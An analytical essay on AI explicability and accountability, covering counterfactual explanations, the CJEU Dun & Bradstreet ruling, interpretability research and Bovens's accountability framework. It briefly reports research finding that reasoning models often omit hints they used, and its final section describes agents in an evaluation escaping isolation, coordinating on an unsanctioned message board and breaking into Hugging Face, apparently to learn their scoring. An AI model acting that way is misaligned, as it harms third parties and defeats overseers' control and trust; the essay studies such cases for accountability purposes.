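The effects add up to −85, which is the gap between 555 and 470. Debt had the largest negative effect, and income had a positive one. But these effects depend on the comparison. If the bank compared this applicant with its typical successful applicant, who earns €3,400, the same income would count as −20. Both figures for income are correct, but a bank that gives either one without naming the comparison may mislead the customer.

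A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the bank could tell the applicant, "If you had spent 20% of your income on debt instead of 30%, we would have approved the loan." That change would have added 30 points and brought the score to exactly 500. This explanation is shorter than the table and suggests cutting monthly debt payments from €900 to €600.

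Other counterfactuals are also true. The applicant would have received the loan with no missed payment (a score of 510), or with €600 more income a month (500). If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, a letter that mentions only debt would leave out the applicant's best ground for a challenge. ISO/IEC note that an explanation for end users can favour inputs they control, and can put ease of understanding ahead of faithfulness to the system's inner workings. Such an explanation is sensible for someone who wants to qualify next year, but it may not help someone who thinks this year's decision was wrong.

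### What EU law lets a person find out

A dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract reached the EU's highest court. An Austrian phone company refused the contract to a customer, whom the court papers call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the information the agency sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

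The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled that this amounts to a right to an explanation. A person can require the organisation to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let the person express a view and contest the decision, which is also the Expert Group's reason for explicability.

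Sending the person a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation also cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for giving no explanation. For profiling like CK's, the Court said that a national court could accept a counterfactual explanation, meaning an account of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. The simple formula in the loan example might be enough if the bank put it into words, since the Court objected to complex formulas.

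The ruling entitles people to less information than an expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive. The expert wanted the agency to disclose the formula and the value it gave CK for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced over the surrounding twelve months, so that CK could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not require all of this in every explanation. In the terms of the loan table, it required explainability but not full transparency.

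An explanation is worth less if the recipient cannot check it, as CK's contradictory information shows. The Court ruled that CK can demand the credit profile the phone company received, and that the agency must explain why it differs from the result it gave her. An organisation that invokes trade secrets or other people's data must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. The person who received an explanation may therefore have to rely on someone else to verify it. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice does not decide the dispute itself, so it left the court in Vienna to apply the ruling to CK. The AI Act contains a separate right to explanation.

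The words "actually applied" also affect the choice of method. ISO/IEC distinguish a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, from a justification, which gives grounds sufficient for the decision whether or not they affected it. Suppose a more complicated program refused the applicant because of their postcode, and a second program then wrote a letter giving their debts as the reason. If the debts alone would have been enough for a refusal, the letter is a justification. ISO/IEC's definition of an explanation covers both rationales and justifications, but the letter would very probably not satisfy the Court's ruling.

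### Explaining large models

The bank's program is easy to explain because it has four inputs and anyone can read its weights. Suppose the bank instead gives a large language model the applicant's bank statements and asks whether to lend. The input is now thousands of words long, and none of the model's billions of parameters stands for debt or income on its own.

The bank can still edit the input and run the model again. If deleting one overdraft from the statements turns a refusal into an approval, the bank has found a counterfactual without looking inside the model. This works with any system the bank can run repeatedly. But the answer might change because of the wording or by chance, so the bank has to repeat each test. It also can't try every possible edit, so it may miss the one that mattered most, such as a different surname.

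Asking the model for its reasons is easier but less reliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better, but these results are a good reason to test a model's own account before treating it as a rationale.

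Researchers can also trace what happens inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, and when they replaced it with activity that represented California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step. They also found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one.

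The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases it captured just part of the computation, and experts could need hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. Bank statements are far longer, so a bank could not use this method to explain refusals to its customers. The bank could instead offer them tested counterfactuals, which the Court of Justice is willing to accept for credit profiling. But neither the applicant nor the bank could learn from a counterfactual about an overdraft whether the applicant's surname had also affected the model's output.

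## Whether explicability is a principle in its own right

The applicant in the loan example wants an explanation in order to contest the refusal or to qualify next year. People usually want explanations for some further purpose like this, and philosophers disagree about whether such a demand can be a moral principle. In Beauchamp and Childress's approach, known as principlism, each principle matters in its own right, and anyone who goes against it needs a good enough reason. If explicability is such a principle, a hospital that uses an opaque program must justify doing so even when the program harms nobody, treats patients fairly and respects their choices. The hospital would need no further justification in that case if explicability only serves the other principles.

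### The argument for a fifth principle

Floridi and Cowls call explicability "the crucial missing piece of the AI ethics jigsaw" and argue for it from each of the medical principles. Beneficence and non-maleficence require people to understand what a system does, autonomy requires them to know how it would act in their place before they delegate a decision to it, and justice requires them to know whom to hold accountable.

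Their argument has four premises, though they leave the last one unstated:

1. People who develop and use AI ought to do good, avoid harm, respect autonomy and act justly.
2. They cannot do so unless people understand AI systems and someone answers for them.
3. The four medical principles do not already contain this demand.
4. If the other principles depend on a demand that they do not contain, that demand is itself a principle.

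Premise 2 is too strong, because it is true of many AI systems but not all of them. The MASAI researchers measured the benefits of AI-supported screening without relying on any account of how Transpara calculates its risk scores. People can also learn from a system's track record what to expect if they delegate a decision to it. Understanding matters more when nobody has run a trial, as in the pneumonia project, where readable rules let the researchers see the danger for patients with asthma. The critics mostly accept premise 2 and attack premises 3 and 4.

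### Deriving explicability from the medical principles

Ursin and colleagues deny premise 3. The seven radiology statements they reviewed all call for some understanding of AI systems and give the technology's opacity as a reason. None of the seven cited a framework with explicability as a fifth principle. The French radiologists adapted the Asilomar principles, and the European Society of Radiology adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics. Most of the reasons the statements give are familiar from medicine, such as avoiding errors and keeping patients informed.

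Ursin and colleagues trace the demand for explicability back to the existing principles. Non-maleficence and beneficence require doctors to catch a program's errors before those errors harm a patient, and give doctors grounds to insist that manufacturers build explainable programs. Respect for autonomy requires informed consent, which a patient cannot give without understanding what the doctor found. Even a patient with an untreatable disease may want to know how doctors assessed it. Justice gives a patient who is refused treatment a claim to an explanation, in case the refusal was a mistake or an act of prejudice.

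They also have reasons for keeping the list short. Beauchamp and Childress present their principles as part of a morality that everyone shares, and a principle made for one technology might not be universal. Each addition also makes the others seem less important and their interactions harder to follow. Ursin and colleagues mention longer lists in some medical fields, with seven principles for public health, ten for global health nursing and sixteen for AI in nuclear medicine.

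The derivation depends on whether the medical principles imply the demand for explicability, not on the seven statements, which are a small sample from one specialty. In medicine the principles clearly do imply it, because doctors already have a duty to inform their patients. The argument from autonomy is weaker when a bank refuses a customer, since the customer does not consent to the refusal. The argument from justice still applies there, and it is close to the Expert Group's reason for explicability, that people cannot contest a decision they know nothing about.

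A requirement can also be strict without being a principle in its own right. Informed consent follows from respect for autonomy, but hospitals still treat it as mandatory.

Other critics attack premise 4. They define a principle as a general norm about something worth pursuing as an end, and point out that anyone who says why they want an explanation names a different principle. They call explicability an epistemic requirement, something people must know to follow a principle. Floridi himself took a similar view of transparency in 2009, when he and Matteo Turilli called it a "pro-ethical condition", which can help or hinder ethical principles without being one.

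These critics give the example of a program that controls traffic lights. If traffic flows better and accidents do not increase, it seems odd to switch the program off just because nobody can explain its timing. They admit that harmless cases are hard to identify. A program that sorts X-rays so that radiologists see the urgent ones first might repeatedly place one group of patients last, even though it looks harmless.

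Principles in Beauchamp and Childress's scheme can be outweighed by other principles, so explicability could be a principle even if the benefits of better traffic outweigh it. The traffic-light example therefore leaves the question open. A fairer test would compare two systems that differ only in explicability. Suppose two programs always rank patients for surgery in the same order and cause equal harm, but only one program's rankings can be explained. Many people would still object to the other program, because a patient near the bottom of the list could never find out why they were ranked there.

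Ursin and colleagues can accept this objection, since they agree that explanations can be valuable apart from their results. They would say the patient's complaint is about justice and autonomy. But this answer works only if those two principles cover a claim to be given reasons. Someone who thinks justice concerns only who gets what would need another principle to express the same complaint.

### A principle about other principles

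A defender of explicability as a fifth principle can reply that the critics require too much of a principle. Beauchamp wrote in 1995 that he and Childress used the word "principle" for "the most general normative standards of conduct", but they had originally presented their principles as mid-level ones, which people with rival moral theories could accept for different reasons. They derived the principles from a common morality only in later editions. On the older view, a principle can be fairly specific if the main moral theories support it and it helps people decide what to do.

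Explicability seems to be a principle in its own right. Any plausible theory will hold that professionals cannot take responsibility for a tool they do not understand, and that knowingly using such a tool is reckless.

Principles that serve other principles have also been proposed before. In 2005 the philosopher Joseph DeMarco suggested adding a "mutuality principle" to the four principles of medical ethics, which tells people to find ways of promoting all the basic moral values together. DeMarco thought people should try to prevent conflicts between principles, not just choose one principle and feel regret or pay compensation afterwards. For example, a hospital that often has to decide which of two patients gets its only ventilator ought to buy a second one. DeMarco argued that the mutuality principle cannot be derived from the other four because it is about them.

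This shows that the idea of an enabling principle makes sense, but it gives little support to the claim that explicability is a principle in its own right. None of the medical principles alone requires a hospital to prevent conflicts between principles, so DeMarco had some reason to think that his addition, mutuality, was new. But non-maleficence alone requires a doctor to understand a dangerous tool before using it, so DeMarco's reason for thinking that mutuality cannot be derived from the other principles does not apply to explicability.

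The mid-level test also admits too many principles. Moral theories of every kind support keeping patients' secrets and obtaining their consent, and both rules guide doctors every day. If agreement at this level were enough to make a rule a principle, medicine would have far more than four principles.

### Doctors cannot always explain themselves either

A supporter of the four principles can also object that doctors are black boxes. Psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their decisions often differ from the actual causes, and experienced doctors sometimes act on a hunch. The objection runs as follows:

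1. If explicability is a principle, any use of unintelligible, unaccountable decision-making in medicine violates principlism.
2. Doctors regularly make decisions in this way.
3. Therefore, if explicability is a principle, doctors regularly violate principlism.

Few people would accept that much of ordinary medicine is unacceptable because it doesn't meet the principle of explicability, which was written for AI, but applying the principle only to AI looks like a double standard.

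The defender of explicability rejects step 2. Doctors absorb the norms of their profession during training, and outsiders can study those norms even when a doctor cannot say what prompted a decision. The developers of an AI system also make choices, such as how to label the data, but nothing reliably ties the system's outputs to norms that a profession has examined and accepted.

This answer explains doctors' usual practice better than it explains any particular decision. If a doctor gives one patient less pain relief than the guidelines recommend, the guidelines cannot explain that decision. A study of the hospital might find that its doctors undertreat pain in a certain group of patients, but an auditor can look for the same kind of statistical pattern in the outputs of an opaque program. Large language models also learn from medical textbooks and guidelines, so they differ less from doctors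 in this respect than a program trained only on patient records does.

The objection has simpler flaws. Step 2 implies that doctors are unaccountable, but a doctor who acts on a hunch can still face a complaint, a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. Step 1 leaves out the fact that one principle can outweigh another. A surgeon who causes pain to cure a patient does not violate principlism, and neither does a doctor who acts on a good hunch in an emergency. For the same reason, a principle of explicability would not automatically rule out an opaque program that saves enough lives.

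### Explaining decisions, whoever makes them

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, avoids the double standard differently, by attaching the demand for an explanation to the decision instead of the decision-maker. Robbins's daughter has to explain herself when she hits her brother, but "I don't know" is a good answer when she suddenly starts to dance. It would be strange to respond to the hitting by requiring all children to be explicable. Similarly, refusing someone a loan calls for an explanation whether a program or a bank employee does it.

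According to Robbins, explicability is meant to give people meaningful control over a system, so that they can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule its output. The explanation is therefore mainly for the doctor or loan officer who uses the system, because a customer may not know whether a given level of debt is a good reason to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice recognised a broader purpose in the Dun & Bradstreet case, where the explanation was for the person affected. Robbins treats the customer's interest in contesting a decision as a separate ethical goal.

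Robbins worries that a general principle of explicability would prevent the use of helpful, low-risk systems. One example is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and was on average 30 seconds faster. Robbins argues that it cannot cause harm, because a caller whose case it misses is no worse off than if the program had not been used. But Robbins concedes in a footnote that operators might come to assume that nothing is wrong whenever the program does not raise an alert. In that case it could do harm. An explanation of the program's outputs would not reveal this problem, though a trial with real operators might.

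The Expert Group already asks for less explicability where errors matter less, and the AI4People paper limits its recommendation to "socially significant decisions". Robbins replies that once a principle specifies which decisions need explaining, it is no longer about AI. This is a good point, and it implies that if a bank owes customers an explanation when a program refuses them a loan, it should also owe them one when an employee does. The right in the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions, so it would not apply to the employee's decision.

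The "catch" in Robbins's title is a catch-22 in requiring AI to be explicable. An explanation helps a loan officer only if the officer already knows which considerations are acceptable. But a bank that knows this could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

The catch leaves out the difference between knowing which factors are acceptable and knowing how much each should count. A bank may be certain that debts matter and height does not, but still need thousands of repayment records to find out whether a missed payment should lower a credit score by 15 points or 40. Likewise, doctors could not have written down the pneumonia model's risk estimates from their own knowledge, but they could recognise its error about asthma. Robbins sets aside models like these, which people can read directly. The catch is a stronger objection to explanations that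 a second program produces for a model nobody can read.

### Whether explanations have any ethical value

*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) divides AI outputs into those that people can verify and those that they cannot. A biopsy will show whether a program was right to classify a mole as cancerous, but no such check exists when a program picks the best candidate for a job. Even if the new employee does well, someone the company rejected might have done better.

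Robbins argues that explanations have no ethical value, whether or not people can check a program's output. If they can check it, they do not need to know how the program reached it. If they cannot, they need an explanation but have no way to tell whether the one they get is accurate. The explanation puts patterns that no human can read into ordinary words, and Robbins compares judging it to judging a translation without knowing the original language. Such explanations can still be useful for research. For example, if one points to an unexpected feature of cancerous moles, scientists can test whether the feature matters. But where ethics requires an interpretable system, Robbins advises avoiding black boxes altogether.

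Both halves of the argument are overstated. A biopsy normally follows only when the program or the doctor suspects cancer, so if the program wrongly clears a mole, the patient may go home without anyone checking the result. An explanation might help in that case, for instance by showing that the program had reacted to the lighting in the photograph.

Even when nobody can verify an output, people can test some explanations without reading the model. If changing only the surname on an application consistently turns a refusal into an approval, the bank has learned that surnames affect its decisions, which obviously matters ethically. Robbins is right that such tests cannot clear a program of discrimination, because it may use a combination of address, job history and other details as a proxy for ethnicity. But the tests still have some ethical value because they can expose a wrongful decision.

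### Good reasons and actual reasons

Some ethicists propose replacing transparency with justifiability. They call a system justifiable if it helps people understand why its decision is correct, regardless of how it reached that decision. They imagine an opaque program that recommends a treatment and a second program that explains why the recommendation is correct.

One example is a man with late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite, and he sees little point in living if he cannot enjoy food with his community. A computer program recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates in its data with things that matter to the choice. If he learned only that his ethnicity had influenced the recommendation, he might reject good advice. A justification that mentioned the ulcers and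 the meals would help both him and his doctor, who had overlooked how much food meant to him.

Justifiability works well in this example because the patient makes the decision and can judge the reasons on their merits. It works less well for a rejected loan applicant. Suppose a bank's program in effect requires a credit score of 720 from black applicants and 660 from white ones. The bank rejects a black applicant with a score of 680 and explains in a letter that it requires 720. The applicant can't detect the discrimination from this letter, because requiring 720 would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone.

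Supporters of justifiability reply that regular audits would expose the inconsistent thresholds. They add that reading a program's code would work no better, since using race in a calculation does not prove that a procedure is unfair. Audits are necessary, but they require the records of many applicants, which no single applicant has, and they become harder if the letters give a different plausible reason each time.

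In ISO/IEC's terms, the man with cancer needs a justification, because he wants to know which treatment is best for him. The loan applicant needs a rationale, which the Court of Justice also demanded. Justifiability is therefore a good standard for advice but a poor substitute for transparency when people want to contest a decision someone else has made about them.

### One extra principle or three?

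While the critics think five principles are too many, Loi, Heitz and Christen (2020) arrive at seven in *A comparative assessment and synthesis of twenty ethics codes*. They found three kinds of instructions for organisations in the codes: control and document their systems, inform people about them, and assign responsibility. They turn these into principles of control, transparency and accountability, and add them to the four from medicine.

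There are good reasons to divide explicability into parts. Intelligibility and accountability can exist without each other, as in the earlier example of a bank and its software supplier, and control is a further requirement. A bank might publish a clear description of its program and name a manager who answers for it, but keep no record of which version made which decision. It would be nominally transparent and accountable, but could not reconstruct what had gone wrong.

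Loi and colleagues call their three additions procedural principles and say that these support the ethical values in the other four. Ursin and colleagues give explicability almost exactly the same role, so the two groups disagree mainly about whether something that supports other values should be called a principle.

The same three researchers helped edit the Swiss Alliance for Data-Intensive Services' *Code of Ethics for Data-Based Value Creation* (2020), which gives a reason not to put too much weight on the number of principles. In a comparison of twenty sets of guidelines, the editors found very similar instructions about biased algorithms under headings such as fairness, control, trust and robustness. They concluded that the headings are a poor guide to a document's instructions.

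### What depends on the word "principle"

Explicability meets three of the four tests for telling principles apart. People can define it without mentioning harm, autonomy or justice. A system can be explicable but harmful, or opaque but beneficial. An auditor checking whether customers understand a decision needs different evidence from one checking whether it harmed them. The dispute is about the fourth test, whether explicability rests on a moral reason of its own. Critics say it does not, and they have the better case. In the examples in this debate, every complaint about opacity is also a complaint about harm, autonomy or justice, provided that justice includes a claim to be given reasons.

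Whether explicability counts as a separate principle makes little difference in everyday practice. Ursin and colleagues reject it as a fifth principle but still conclude that doctors must not use opaque systems without some degree of explicability. A hospital that agreed with them could ask its suppliers for the same information as one that agreed with Floridi and Cowls, who do count it as a principle.

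Whether explicability is a separate principle matters when a hospital has to weigh it against something else. For example, one screening program might be opaque and find 7 cancers per 1,000 women, while another is readable and finds 6. The main argument for the readable program is that doctors could catch its mistakes. A hospital that counts this advantage under non-maleficence and again under explicability has counted the same reason twice, and may therefore choose the program that misses one more cancer per 1,000 women. If a large trial later showed that the opaque program was no more harmful, most of the reason for preferring the readable one would disappear, but a hospital that treated explicability as an independent principle might still give it full weight.

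Whether explicability is a principle also affects who has to make the case. If it is, a developer has to justify every opaque system, but if not, a person who wants an explanation may first have to show which other principle is at stake. That would be unfair to someone who suspects that a bank turned them down because of their surname, since they would need the explanation to find the evidence. Organisations should therefore have to explain decisions such as those on loans and parole even without proof of harm or discrimination, though a firm requirement can achieve this as well as a principle can.

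Ursin and colleagues see some value in keeping explicability as a named concept, because it reminds doctors that informing a patient takes more effort than disclosing facts. But explicability could serve as that reminder without being a top-level principle. The Expert Group could have based its transparency requirement on autonomy, fairness and the prevention of harm instead, without changing what developers had to do.

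## Accountability: who must answer, to whom and for what

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), repeats the theory that it goes back to William I of England, who in 1085 made property holders declare what they owned for the Domesday survey. The word now mostly refers to authorities answering to citizens, rather than landowners answering to a king.

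Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains that the word "accountability" now resembles "a dustbin filled with good intentions". People often call an organisation accountable just to praise it as open, fair and responsive. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens calls this accountability as a virtue and separates it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which someone can hold an actor to account. The mechanism sense is more useful for telling principles apart, because the virtue sense already includes transparency and fairness.

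### An actor, a forum and possible consequences

Accountability as a mechanism is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

Bovens insists that an actor is accountable only if it could face consequences, since otherwise it is just supplying information. Consequences can include fines or a minister's forced resignation, and an ombudsman with no power to punish may still persuade a parliament to act. A bank that only publishes its program's error rates is not yet accountable for them, because it doesn't have to reply to anyone who reads them.

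Accountability differs from explainability mainly because an actor accounts for its own conduct. The explanations of the refused loan concerned a program's output, such as why the applicant scored 470. The bank's account would cover why it bought the program, how it tested it and what it did about complaints. A bank can often give a good account of its conduct even when nobody can explain the output.

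*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) applies this relationship to AI and adds three conditions. The actor must recognise the forum's authority; otherwise it reports only by choice. The forum must be able to question the actor from outside, because "to be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all". The arrangement must also limit the actor's power over the task it has taken on.

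They also list seven things that anyone setting up such an arrangement has to specify. In their example of a loan, the context is lending, the agent is the bank, the forum is the customer, the range is the program that assesses creditworthiness, the standard concerns discriminatory data, the process is a request for an explanation, and the implication may be a revised decision. If the forum were instead the bank's shareholders, the standard would probably be profit, and the same program might meet it.

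According to Novelli and colleagues, lawmakers use accountability for four goals: compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. In their view, an arrangement that lacks one of these, even enforcement, can still work as a substitute for full accountability. Bovens's stricter rule is better for AI guidance, because without it a company could come close to qualifying as accountable just by issuing an annual report.

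### What the 2019 Guidelines and the EU-US definition require

The Expert Group's accountability requirement has four parts:

- Auditability: assessors can examine the system, and independent auditors should be able to do so if it affects fundamental rights.
- Minimising and reporting negative impacts: the organisation assesses risks, reports what contributed to a bad outcome, and protects whistle-blowers and others who raise concerns.
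- Trade-offs: when requirements conflict, the organisation weighs them openly, documents its choice and answers for it.
- Redress: people who suffer an unjust adverse impact have an accessible way to get it put right.

The table compares these parts with Bovens's elements, using a data protection authority as the bank's forum.

| Element | In the loan example | Closest part of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
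| An actor and a forum | The bank and the authority | None |
| An obligation to answer | The law requires the bank to reply | None |
| Explaining and justifying conduct | The bank says how it chose and tested the program | Reporting, trade-offs |
| Questions from the forum | The authority asks for the test results | Auditability |
| Judgement | The authority finds that the bank broke the rules | None |
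| Possible consequences | A fine, or an order to decide again | Redress |

The main gap is in the first row, because the Expert Group does not specify who the forum is and accepts evaluations by internal auditors. For many systems, a company could therefore audit itself, file the report and handle complaints at its own service desk, which is close to being accountable only to itself.

The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also defines accountability without mentioning a forum or consequences. It bases accountability on "an allocated responsibility", which may come from regulation, agreement or delegation. For systems, accountability means that someone can trace actions to one particular entity. For governance, it means an obligation to account for one's activities, complete one's tasks, accept responsibility for them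 and disclose the results transparently. The Council amended 24 terms in the second edition (2024), but not this one.

The *Glossary of Terms* (2024) from the NTIA, an American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, defines AI accountability as the process of holding entities answerable for the risks and harms of their systems. It makes a more useful distinction between "accountability inputs", such as audits and information about a system, and the consequences that regulators, courts and markets impose. Under this distinction, most of the European requirement consists of inputs.

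### Responsibility, liability, auditability and traceability

Suppose a hospital's dosing program recommends ten times the right dose of a drug, and a nurse gives it to a patient. Each of the ideas related to accountability refers to a different aspect of this case.

| Term | In this case | Why it is not yet accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Traceability | Logs show which version of the program recommended the dose, and from what data | Nobody has to read the logs |
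| Auditability | An assessor could examine the program and its design | Nobody has to commission an audit or act on it |
| Responsibility | A developer put a decimal point in the wrong place and knows it | Nobody has asked the developer about it |
| Liability | The hospital's insurer has to compensate the patient | The insurer can pay without anyone explaining what happened |
| Accountability | The hospital's director must justify its checks to an inspectorate that can restrict its work | |

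Responsibility is the hardest of these to separate from accountability, partly because of language. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and several other languages have no exact equivalent of "accountability". The French text of the GDPR, for example, calls its accountability principle *responsabilité*. Official bodies also disagree. The NTIA points out that the OECD distinguishes accountability from responsibility and liability. The EU-US definition, however, makes responsibility part of accountability. The OECD's separation is better, because the developer in the example can be fully responsible without anyone finding out.

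Auditability does not require a company to show its model to the auditor. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A bank could use one to prove that a particular decision came from the model its auditors had approved. This would guard against deception like that in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which the paper cites, where software behaved differently under test. The proof would not establish that the approved model was good, or that anyone had to answer for it.

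### Accountability as a part of explicability

Guidance classifies accountability in three ways. Floridi and Cowls include it in explicability because people need to understand why a serious harm occurred before they can hold anyone accountable for it.

In the first, a private foundation awards scholarships with a published formula. An applicant learns that she lost 20 points because her school was missing from a table, and the formula counted a missing school as the worst in the country. The explanation is complete and anyone can see the mistake. But the foundation has no appeals procedure, and no law or regulator requires it to reconsider. The trustees explained the score as a favour and can ignore her next letter, so the decision is explicable but nobody is accountable for it.

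In the second, a self-driving car in Germany swerves and injures a cyclist, and engineers cannot work out why its neural network made it swerve. German law makes a car's keeper, usually the owner, liable for injuries caused by its operation, except in cases such as force majeure. Under this strict liability, the cyclist does not have to prove that anyone was at fault, so the keeper must pay even though the engineers cannot explain the swerve.

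The first case clearly shows explicability without accountability. The second is less clear. Novelli and colleagues treat strict liability as accountability without moral responsibility. On Bovens's definition, however, the actor must also explain and justify its conduct, and here the owner's insurer may only pay compensation. Full accountability would require someone who could question the owner about maintenance or the manufacturer about testing. Both could answer without understanding the swerve.

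The cyclist may also have a product liability claim against the manufacturer. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on such claims and leaves room for national rules based on fault, contract or other kinds of strict liability. The new rules extend to AI and other software (Covington, 2025) and make manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. The cyclist would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. But if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the causal link, provided the cyclist shows that it is likely. This shifts some of the burden of an opaque system to the manufacturer, which can try to rebut the presumption.

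Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that, after a correction to the text, the new rules cover products that reach the market after 8 December. Older products stay under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. This matters for software that changes every few weeks. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that many governments were making little progress in mid-2026. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

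The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national law still largely governs these claims.

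Floridi and Cowls's reason is therefore good for fault-based liability, where a claimant has to show what somebody did wrong. It is much weaker for strict liability, where a court can make someone pay for a harm that nobody fully understands. Even under fault-based liability, it may matter most to understand the company's decisions, which the best explanation of a neural network does not reveal.

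### Accountability as a part of fairness

The 2019 Guidelines link accountability to fairness, whose procedural side includes being able to contest a decision and get redress. This link fits the case of the scholarship applicant, who complains of unfair treatment. It also partly fits the cyclist's case, since leaving an injured stranger with the hospital bill would be unfair.

The link is weaker when there is no victim. If a self-driving car runs a red light on an empty street, nobody has suffered an injustice or needs redress. The operator should still have to report the incident, for safety reasons, to a regulator that can take the cars off the road. Similarly, a government department that spends public money on a useless program should have to explain the spending to auditors, even if the program treats everyone equally.

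Fairness is therefore a good reason for redress, but it covers only some of what the Expert Group includes under accountability. Auditing and reporting also serve safety, privacy and the proper use of money. Conversely, the new product liability rules do not cover all unfair treatment. They do not make a manufacturer liable for pure economic loss or discrimination alone, so the refused loan applicant would need a different law.

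### Accountability as a condition that covers the other principles

On the third view, accountability applies to every other requirement. Novelli and colleagues find this view in the Expert Group's work, alongside the narrower list of audits and redress, and call accountability a "meta-principle" that ensures compliance with the rest. The GDPR makes a version of this view binding. An organisation that decides how to use personal data must follow principles such as fairness, transparency and accuracy, and be able to show that it does. Scaramuzza and colleagues focus on accountability because it covers the regulatory requirements that bind the other dimensions of trustworthy AI.

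The third placement fits better than the other two because every other requirement has little force if nobody has to answer for breaking it. For example, a bank can owe one authority an account of its data security and another an account of its lending, and accountability has the same structure in both cases.

But accountability only enforces the standards that the forum applies. Suppose the managers of a video app must explain to investors every month how long people spent watching, and lose their bonuses if the figure falls. The managers are thoroughly accountable, because they answer difficult questions from a forum and face serious consequences. But the app may be keeping teenagers awake until three in the morning, and nobody has asked the managers about safety. This arrangement could satisfy guidance that requires accountability without naming a forum and a standard.

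The third placement also makes accountability look like only a tool for enforcing other principles, but there is some reason to think it is more than that. A hospital director who answers to nobody might happen to choose excellent, fair and well-explained AI systems. The patients would be treated well, but they would depend entirely on the director's goodwill and could do nothing if it ran out. Their complaint would be that the director's power has no limit, and Novelli and colleagues make the limitation of power one of their conditions for accountability. A critic could call this a complaint about fair procedure, but it would remain even after every decision had been explained and found to be fair. There is therefore a stronger case for an independent moral reason behind accountability than behind explicability.

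### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

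California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot".

Traceability worked well here, since METR could establish how many agents took part and form a view of their motives. But records of the agents' actions are not enough to establish whether the attack was foreseeable. That depends on what people at OpenAI knew, which warnings they had and who approved the safeguards, so the court will also need evidence about the company's conduct.

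The agents themselves poorly fit Bovens's definition of an actor. They can produce text about their reasons, but they have no money, licence or career to lose, and if OpenAI retrains or deletes a model, OpenAI bears the loss. Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed or used an AI system cannot argue in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

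That leaves the people and the company to hold to account. Bovens calls the difficulty of finding the right person in a large organisation "the problem of many hands" and describes four ways of dealing with it. A forum can hold to account the organisation itself, its most senior official, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. California has chosen to hold the organisation to account, so it does not have to work out who made which mistake. Bovens considers the individual approach the most morally adequate, but the state would then have to separate the decisions of everyone who built the agents, designed the evaluation or was supposed to keep it isolated.

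Several forums may also judge the same conduct by different standards, a problem known as "many eyes". METR could investigate and publish its findings, but it cannot fine anyone. Hugging Face might want compensation, but it could not claim under the EU's new product liability rules even in a future case, because only natural persons can. A court can order remedies, but only for breaches of the law.

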